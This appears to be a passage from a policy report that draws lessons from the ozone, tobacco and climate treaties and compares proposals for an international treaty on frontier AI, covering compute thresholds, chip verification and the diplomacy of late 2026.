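Poorer countries had used few CFCs and wanted refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol gave those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year an extra ten years to comply. Since 1990 it has had a Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of switching to other chemicals. A poorer country that cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived can notify the secretariat. The parties then cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the matter.

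Each party to the Montreal Protocol reports its production, imports and exports of ozone-depleting substances every year, and a committee reviews the figures. The 1987 text left the parties to decide at their first meeting how to deal with breaches. In 1995, Russia admitted that it could not stop making CFCs on time. The other parties supported international funding to convert its factories but restricted its CFC exports, and Russia ended production in 2000. Convention 108 lacks the money and power to do anything similar.

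### What happened to the ozone layer

Countries have phased out more than 99 per cent of the production and consumption of controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to *Ozone Layer on Track for Full Recovery Amid Recent Progress, WMO Says*. If they keep complying, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranked the 2025 ozone hole the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Ozone loss was greater in the 2026 hole, which NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes to the weather.

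Some of the fall in CFC use would have happened without the treaty. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from an advocacy institute, traces the first reductions to boycotts of spray cans in the 1970s. The Secretariat's estimate that the protocol will avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century assumes that use would otherwise have grown by 3 to 3.5 per cent a year, a scenario it calls extreme. Even so, the treaty probably made a difference, because many countries stopped making the same chemicals roughly on its timetable.

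Ozone depletion was also an unusually manageable problem. Few factories could make CFCs in the late 1980s, so governments could monitor output, according to the course notes *LAWS666 — Unit 10 — Background and Issues*. Governments could measure that output by weight, and manufacturers could develop and sell replacements.

Compliance with the same treaty was weaker for methyl bromide, a pesticide that the parties added later, because the replacements were unattractive and complying cost more. According to the same notes, big agricultural exporters claimed so many "critical use" exemptions that they threatened to make the rule ineffective. Some countries making progress on replacements worried that competitors would ask for exemptions instead.

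The protocol's definition of production also leaves out feedstock, the chemicals that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals, but some of this material leaks. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research finding that rising feedstock emissions, along with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. The drafters presumably left feedstock out because they thought it would never reach the atmosphere, much as the AI Convention's drafters left out systems that nobody outside the laboratory could use.

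### Tobacco: a treaty that nearly everyone joined

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003 and in force since 2005, calls for tobacco taxes, restrictions on smoking in public places, advertising bans and health warnings. It has no penalties. By 2019 it had 181 parties, but the United States had signed without ratifying.

Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a study in the medical journal BMJ, tested whether the convention had reduced smoking. They collected figures on cigarette consumption per adult from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which smoke over 95 per cent of the world's cigarettes. They then used two methods:

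- An interrupted time series analysis measured the trend before 2003 and checked whether it changed afterwards.
- A forecasting model learned how consumption had varied with each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. It then predicted consumption after 2003 as if nothing else had changed.

Neither method showed that the convention had sped up the global decline in smoking, which had begun around 1985. By 2008 the average adult smoked about 150 more cigarettes a year than the model predicted, but this was within the model's 95 per cent range, which extended to 364 above the prediction. The researchers got the same result when they measured from 1999, when negotiations began, or from the year each country became bound by the convention.

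The global average hid a difference between richer and poorer countries. By 2013 adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules. Rising incomes also made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries, and the EU required countries that wanted to join it to adopt strict tobacco laws.

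The study had no proper comparison group because almost every country joined the convention. Its data covered only seven African countries and left out chewing tobacco, water pipes and loose tobacco. Ten years may also have been too short to detect an effect. The range around the forecast was wide enough that a modest benefit remains possible.

Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) later reached the opposite conclusion in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*. They compared the ten years before each country ratified with the ten years after, looking at smokers under 25, who respond most to prices and rules, and at people aged 45 to 59 who had quit. Across 170 countries, they estimated 24 million fewer young smokers than the earlier trend implied, and 2 million more people who had quit.

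Paraje and colleagues argue that the BMJ study used the wrong start date, since only five countries ratified in 2003, and that consumption in the 1970s is a poor guide to trends 30 years later. These are fair points, although the BMJ team also tested the year each country became bound. But Paraje and colleagues' estimate is fragile. Its 95 per cent range runs from 0.4 million to 47.6 million, and it excludes China, which has about a third of the world's smokers and where smoking among the young rose. Their data also come partly from statistical modelling that smooths out sudden changes, which is why the BMJ team avoided such data. The two studies' findings also conflict on where the convention helped. In the BMJ study rich countries did better than expected, while Paraje and colleagues found that the decline in youth smoking there slowed.

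There is better evidence that the tobacco convention changed laws. *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021) found a link between the time since a country had ratified and its adoption of smoking bans and pictorial warnings. Paraje and colleagues call tax the most effective measure, yet they count only 23 of 160 countries that raised tax as a share of the leading brand's price by ten percentage points or more between 2008 and 2012. In those countries the fall in youth smoking attributed to the convention was about three times as large. Most parties seem to have chosen the measures that were easiest for them, as Britain did when it implemented Convention 108.

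The convention also helped governments that wanted to regulate tobacco. Philip Morris brought an investment claim against Uruguay over its rules on cigarette packs and lost in 2016. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes the treaty as being of paramount importance to Uruguay's defence. An AI treaty could similarly help a small country defend its safety law against a challenge from a foreign developer.

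### Climate: from binding targets to self-set ones

The climate treaties began like the ozone treaties. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change set general duties in 1992, and the Kyoto Protocol added binding limits in 1997, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Geography/Environmental Studies 339*. Industrialised countries had to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no targets.

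The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol on ozone unanimously in 1988. But in 1997 it voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argues that protecting the ozone layer was worth so much to Americans that the United States would have gained even by acting alone, while it could expect high costs and small benefits from Kyoto.

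Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. Canada was far above its target and withdrew in 2012, before the rule could apply to it. The protocol had no trade restrictions against non-members, so Canada lost little by leaving.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires every party to set its own target, report on progress and submit a new target every five years, but it does not legally require parties to reach their targets. Its compliance committee cannot punish anyone. Almost every state joined, and the agreement took effect in less than a year. The United States has since left twice, most recently on 27 January 2026 (Zaelke 2026, *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*).

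Some governments have probably cut emissions further because of the Paris Agreement, since campaigners and courts can use their reports to hold them to account. But the agreement gained near-universal membership by letting each government decide how much to do. The AI Convention similarly lets each party choose its measures for private companies.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

Three cases cannot show what treaties usually achieve. Steven Hoffman, who led the BMJ study, also led a much broader review, published in the journal PNAS in 2022. He describes it in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Over ten years, his team went through 24,096 records, found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, and combined their results on a common scale.

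Only trade and finance treaties measurably achieved their aims, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. According to Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results, including an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

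The researchers also found that, in treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were associated with better results, while arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. This is discouraging for Convention 108+ and the AI Convention, which rely on oversight and reporting.

The enforcement finding deserves some caution, though. CTV News reported how many of the treaties in the review had such mechanisms:

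| Field | Treaties | With enforcement mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, the evidence that enforcement works therefore comes from two environmental treaties. Those treaties may have worked for other reasons, such as cheap substitutes. The review shows that enforcement is promising and rare, but it cannot show that adding sanctions to a human rights treaty would make that treaty effective.

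A researcher told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work*, that trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. This is probably because each party gets something its partners can take away. Convention 108 offered a weak incentive of this kind by promising free data flows, which persuaded Britain to legislate.

Two more results bear on AI. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to do better, perhaps because large groups weaken the text to reach consensus. The effects were largest around signing, smaller after ratification and absent after entry into force. If that is right, the AI Convention may already have had much of whatever effect it will have.

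### Why states comply, and with what

The ozone record also bears on an older dispute about why states comply with treaties. *On Compliance* (1993), by the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that states generally intend to comply with the treaties they join. They negotiate the text, so it usually suits their interests, and reconsidering every rule would take a lot of effort. They usually fall short because the wording is ambiguous, they lack money or skill, or change takes time. Sanctions are costly and rarely used, so Chayes and Chayes preferred reporting, discussion and practical help.

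In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance was high but replied that this proved little, because governments mostly sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty gives states more to gain from cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. For example, a treaty that required AI developers to publish a safety policy would need little enforcement, because several already do, while one that required a company to postpone a training run as its rivals continued would need a lot.

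Later research has focused on separating a treaty's effect from existing differences between states that join and states that don't. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that committed to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict currency payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that these countries already differed from the rest, and that the commitment mostly screened out those likely to break it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins responded the same year by comparing similar countries, and still found a substantial effect. Similarly, Convention 108's parties may have good laws because of the kind of states that joined, rather than because of the treaty.

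The ozone treaties give some support to both sides. The Multilateral Fund and the ten-year delay treat non-compliance as a lack of means, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend, and they suited most poorer countries. The trade bans address governments unwilling to comply. Russia received money and faced export restrictions at the same time. On Sunstein's argument, the protocol seems to have required little of the United States beyond its own interest, which fits Downs and his colleagues' account.

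Their account looks stronger on climate. A country cannot usefully punish another's emissions by emitting more, because that harms everyone. It needs a separate penalty, such as a trade restriction, and neither Kyoto nor Paris has one. The same problem could be worse for frontier AI. If one state broke a limit on dangerous training, others might respond by abandoning it too, which would make everyone less safe.

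### Which of the ozone conditions hold for frontier AI

| Condition | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes, a handful of companies |
| Measurable output | Tonnes of a named chemical | Partly, through training computation |
| Substitutes | Available for most uses | None with the same abilities |
| Benefit from acting alone | Large for the United States | Disputed |
| Something to withhold from outsiders | Trade in CFCs and products containing them | Advanced chips, if the countries that control them take part |
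| Agreed evidence of harm | A measured hole in the ozone layer | Some incidents, but experts disagree about the larger risks |

The small number of producers is the most encouraging similarity. It means an AI treaty could copy Montreal's rule that the ratifying states must account for most of the activity before the treaty takes effect. Under such a rule, a treaty on frontier AI could not take effect without both the United States and China, so either could block it.

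AI development is harder to measure than CFC production. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage no matter who makes it or when, but developers keep finding ways to build equally capable AI systems with less computation. Parties would need to revise any computing threshold often, and even adjustments under the Montreal Protocol, the fastest procedure in any of these treaties, take about a year.

The lack of substitutes matters most for a treaty that would halt or cap development. CFC makers could sell the same customers another chemical, but a company that stopped training larger models would have nothing equivalent to sell. Rules that require testing, secure storage of weights or isolation during cybersecurity tests are closer to the ozone case, because a developer can follow them and still sell its model. Compliance would take time and money, and a company in a close race might still resent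 the delay.

Whether the leading states want a treaty at all may depend on how much they gain by acting alone. A government that makes its own developers test more carefully protects its people from some accidents, whatever other countries do. But its rules don't protect them from a foreign developer's model, and it may fear falling behind commercially or militarily. Governments had no comparable military concern about CFCs.

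## Proposals for a treaty on frontier AI

Proposals for a treaty on frontier AI differ mainly in when they would limit developers. Under a framework convention, governments would agree on principles first and set limits in later protocols. Under a conditional treaty, companies could build larger models until one failed its safety checks. A direct agreement would ban the largest training runs from the start. All three would need the United States and China to take part to have much effect. In November 2026, neither country signed even the non-binding Paris Call, a declaration on frontier AI that nine other governments accepted.

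### Three designs compared

The most detailed framework proposal is by Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Scholefield and colleagues proposed the conditional treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until it can be done safely. In November 2025, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

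| | Framework with protocols | Conditional treaty | Ban on large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties needed | A core group first, eventually all states | At least the United States and China | The United States and China as leaders, then nearly all states |
| Activity limited | Building and using dangerous models | Developing models above a threshold | Training, some AI research, and owning and making AI chips |
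| Threshold | Four levels of risk | An amount of computation, which safety institutes would set | Ban above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, approval needed above 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Verification | An international agency | Audits, reports from cloud companies, inspections | A register of chips, resident inspectors, intelligence services |
| Penalty for a state | Sanctions, which a council would decide | None specified | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, military force |
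| State programmes | Covered, though military use might get its own protocol | Covered, including military models | Covered, with lighter physical access at sensitive sites |

### A framework with nine possible protocols

Villalobos and Maas accept that the hybrid treaty they recommend could still be too vague. To prevent this, they would list the future protocols in the treaty itself, with dates for negotiating them, and settle at the outset how parties will verify compliance. They would also offer members economic benefits, such as access to one another's markets.

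Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest nine protocols. Three would spread the benefits of AI through wider access to AI tools, AI projects for the public good and a fairer distribution of the income from AI. Four would deal with concentration of power, manipulation of people's beliefs, military use and risks to public safety. The last two would cover joint decisions about future AI and a worldwide debate on questions such as whether AI systems could become sentient.

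They would negotiate the public safety protocol first, because the harm could be catastrophic and might come within a few years. It would sort AI systems into four tiers:

1. Systems with negligible global risk would face no common rules.
2. Systems with manageable risk would need a licence. Governments could issue it, but under common standards that might include outside evaluation and protection of the weights.
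3. Systems with higher but tolerable risk could be built and run only in a joint international laboratory.
4. Nobody could develop systems with unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards existed.

A political council would set the risk levels, a scientific commission would assess models, and an agency would write the standards and monitor compliance. An adjudicator would settle disputes.

The same rules could then work in very different futures. If progress slowed and safety research did well, almost every model would fall into the lower tiers. If AI advanced quickly and nobody could control it reliably, the joint laboratory itself would have to hold back.

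The tiers would be difficult to apply because they depend on measuring risk. Regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage in a nuclear plant to be below one in 10,000 a year, but no established method produces a comparable figure for an AI model. Where scientists disagreed, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use the most cautious credible estimate, which governments and companies with a lot to lose would probably dispute. The third tier is also demanding, since American companies and the Chinese government would have to hand their most valuable projects to a shared laboratory.

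### A treaty that stops work only if tests fail

Scholefield and colleagues rely on existing institutions. Safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would set a computing threshold and revise it. A company that wanted to train a model above the threshold would have to let the institutes test the model at agreed points during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the company's security and management. If an institute concluded that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make sure development paused.

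A treaty that requires a pause only if evidence of danger appears should be easier for a sceptical government to accept than an outright ban. A government that thinks the dangers are exaggerated can sign expecting that the pause will never happen, while one that takes them seriously gets a promise to stop if the evidence appears.

The proposal leaves the institutes to decide what counts as unacceptable, and much depends on that decision. Tests are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that cannot answer difficult questions about biology probably cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may still not be much help to a novice. Scholefield and colleagues cite researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to work backwards from results that would convince policymakers, such as those of a randomised trial of whether non-experts could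 make such a weapon with a model's help. If the parties agreed beforehand on which results would be convincing, a government would find it harder to explain away a bad one.

The other problem is who decides. The deepest tests need security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country, and other countries would have to trust its findings. An American institute could come under pressure from the White House, much as Mexico's data protection regulator was vulnerable to its government. China has no single official institute, although researchers have identified five Chinese bodies that together do similar work. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could conduct inspections to reduce suspicion, but they leave each government to enforce a pause.

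### A ban on the largest training runs

Proposals for a global limit on training predate the 2025 draft. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) borrowed from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. They proposed a threshold of 10<sup>21</sup> operations, to be reviewed at an annual meeting in Geneva. The other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds as high as 10<sup>25</sup>, ten thousand times higher, which shows how little agreement there is on the level at which training becomes dangerous.

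Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but could not retrain them with more than 10<sup>23</sup> further operations. A company planning a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would have to show its code and data to an international technical body, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve.

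To enforce this, the draft would require each party to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to sites that inspectors could monitor within 120 days. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because 16 such chips would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations but two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A hobbyist could therefore train a small model, while an illegal run on unregistered chips would take impractically long.

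The draft would be much faster to update than the treaties on ozone or data protection. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. At first, the council would have only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

This arrangement reflects where frontier developers are based, but it is awkward in practice. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the whole council's agreement, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites, though the two countries' intelligence services would still watch each other. Other parties could comment on amendments but not vote on them.

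The penalties are the most controversial part. If sanctions and other pressure failed, a party could sabotage or bomb another state's data centres, and the other parties would agree not to retaliate. The council would review each attack, usually after it had happened, and an attacker with a veto could block a ruling against itself. A mistaken intelligence report could therefore start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues reply that states already take such action without a treaty, as in the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and that clear rules would make misuse less likely.

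The draft also tries to stop a country from joining, building up its chip industry and then leaving. A party would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it left, though a superpower might refuse.

### What inspectors could and could not see

Chips and data centres are the easiest things to check. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. Two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. Inspectors could follow new chips from these few factories to the data centres that use them, although China is developing its own supply chain.

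Existing chips are harder to trace, and the difficulty depends on the size of the cluster.

| What inspectors would look for | How visible it is |
|---|---|
| Data centres with 100,000 or more chips | Hard to hide because of their size and electricity use |
| Data centres with about 10,000 chips | Intelligence services could probably find them |
| Clusters of about 1,000 chips | Unclear |
| Clusters of fewer than 100 chips | Could be very difficult to find |
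| Whether chips are training a model or running one | Possible with inspectors on site, because training needs much faster connections between chips |
| What a company uses a finished model for | Difficult, and harder as models improve |
| New training methods | Very difficult, because a few researchers may be enough |

Reports can fill some of the gaps. Scholefield and colleagues would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report how much computation each one uses, as banks must do with money. Auditors already inspect security and safety management in the nuclear industry, so similar checks on AI developers would be feasible sooner than reliable tests of the models. Chips that could report their own activity would need an estimated two to five more years of development, so for now verification would depend on people with physical access.

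Algorithmic progress is the most serious problem for any treaty based on computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a legal training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> today, well above the EU's threshold. The largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 chips to less than one. Regulators would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider neither clearly feasible nor morally desirable.

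Scher and colleagues propose banning research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They estimate that leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Whistleblowers would receive protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues accept that small secret projects might still escape notice. The ban would also heavily restrict scientific freedom, and it would probably face a court challenge in the United States.

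Internal use is nearly as hard to police. An inspector may be able to tell that chips are running a finished model, but can't easily tell whether an engineer is using it to fix a billing system or to design the next model. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not yet do much to help create superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Models have improved much since then, and a treaty negotiated now would probably need rules on internal use too.

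### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

Governments discussed frontier AI intensively in November 2026, but produced no binding agreement on it.

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November where the Paris Call was agreed. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, Britain and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, perhaps from an earlier list. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

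The Paris Call goes further than the AI Convention in one respect. Developers commit to having ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", which the convention barely touches. They also promise to disclose known risks and, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support independent evaluation. Governments and companies agree to work on a common framework for evaluating models and to share information about serious incidents. But the declaration sets no deadlines, common risk limits or penalties, and a French safety group, CeSIA, complained that it lacks enforcement power. Because it is a political declaration, a government can ignore it without breaking international law.

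Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no mention of this in the written statements after the talks. The leaders of the two countries that matter most seem to accept a general principle, but nobody could use what they published to judge whether either country was complying. At home, the Trump administration has favoured voluntary measures. In September the president brought together AI executives who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief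 calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and that accountability must reach the companies that build them (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Guterres cannot oblige any state to negotiate a framework, and he did not specify that it should be a treaty. One year would also be very short, since the Council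 of Europe took five years to get from its first committee to a treaty open for signature.

The Barbados summit called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. A treaty that covered only AI's dangers would offer these countries little, which is a practical argument for the protocols on access and benefits that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose.

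Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact is still a proposal. It has a better chance than the Paris Call of including the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, because both are G20 members. But the G20 usually works by consensus, so either could insist on weak wording.

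### Should governments start with a framework?

Supporters of a framework treaty argue that governments can agree on objectives before they are ready to agree on limits. They would leave the most contentious subjects to separate protocols, so a dispute over military AI, for example, need not delay cooperation on safety testing. A single treaty could also prevent governments from scattering related rules across several agreements with different members.

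Sceptics reply that a framework is easy to accept because it requires little. Nine governments signed the Paris Call on the day of the meeting, but it is hard to name anything they now have to do differently. Research on compliance has also found that states often join treaties that require only what they already intended to do. The United States or China could also join the framework and then reject a protocol on training runs, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol.

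The better argument for a framework is that it would help governments prepare for a crisis. Cass-Beggs and colleagues warn that governments surprised by an AI crisis might rush into badly designed measures, and they would rather test measures in advance. The ozone negotiators already had a convention when scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and they agreed on limits within about two years. An AI accident could create similar pressure to act, and diplomats would act faster if they already had a secretariat, voting rules and working relationships.

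A framework treaty's secretariat cannot inspect data centres. In a crisis, governments would need a list of where the chips are, trained inspectors and tests that both sides trust. All of these take years to develop. A framework would help most if it started this work immediately, for example by requiring parties to register large data centres and report serious incidents. One that only set up an annual conference would leave governments with little to build on in a crisis.

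Those who want limits now object mainly to the delay a framework would bring. Scher and colleagues argue that every year of waiting makes a later agreement harder to verify, because more chips spread around the world, developers need less computation, and governments may build secret facilities. They also think a halt must come before somebody trains a dangerous model, because afterwards inspectors would have to control its use as well. Supporters of a framework can answer that an immediate ban is not currently available, because neither the United States nor China has agreed to one. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will is missing and describe a staged route to their own treaty that begins with transparency and confidence-building.

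A framework might also give false assurance. Governments that signed one could tell voters they had dealt with the problem, and legislators might put off national rules. The AI Convention already lets governments say they are bound by a treaty on AI, although it does not address the specific dangers of frontier models. Published reports would reduce the risk of false assurance, since journalists and opposition politicians could see which governments had done nothing.

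Some researchers doubt that governments need a new treaty, at least for now. Klein and Patrick, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), argue that the issues, actors and geopolitics are too complicated for any single global body. They expect overlapping institutions to deal with different parts of the problem, starting with non-binding agreements and shared norms. Their prediction matches the events of 2026 fairly well. However, voluntary arrangements become less effective the more a company or government stands to gain by ignoring them.

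The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a duty to act. They combine the human right to life with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to prevent serious and irreversible harm. If they are right, a government can regulate developers without waiting for a new treaty. But they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal meaning, and outside Europe few people could ask an international court to apply it. The duty also leaves open which training runs a government should stop.

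The United States and China could also start with something narrower than a framework, and to some extent they have. After an earlier summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents between the two countries (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A working channel could do more in an emergency than a convention that neither had ratified. But it would leave out other countries, including those that a dangerous American or Chinese model could harm, and either government could stop using it at any time.
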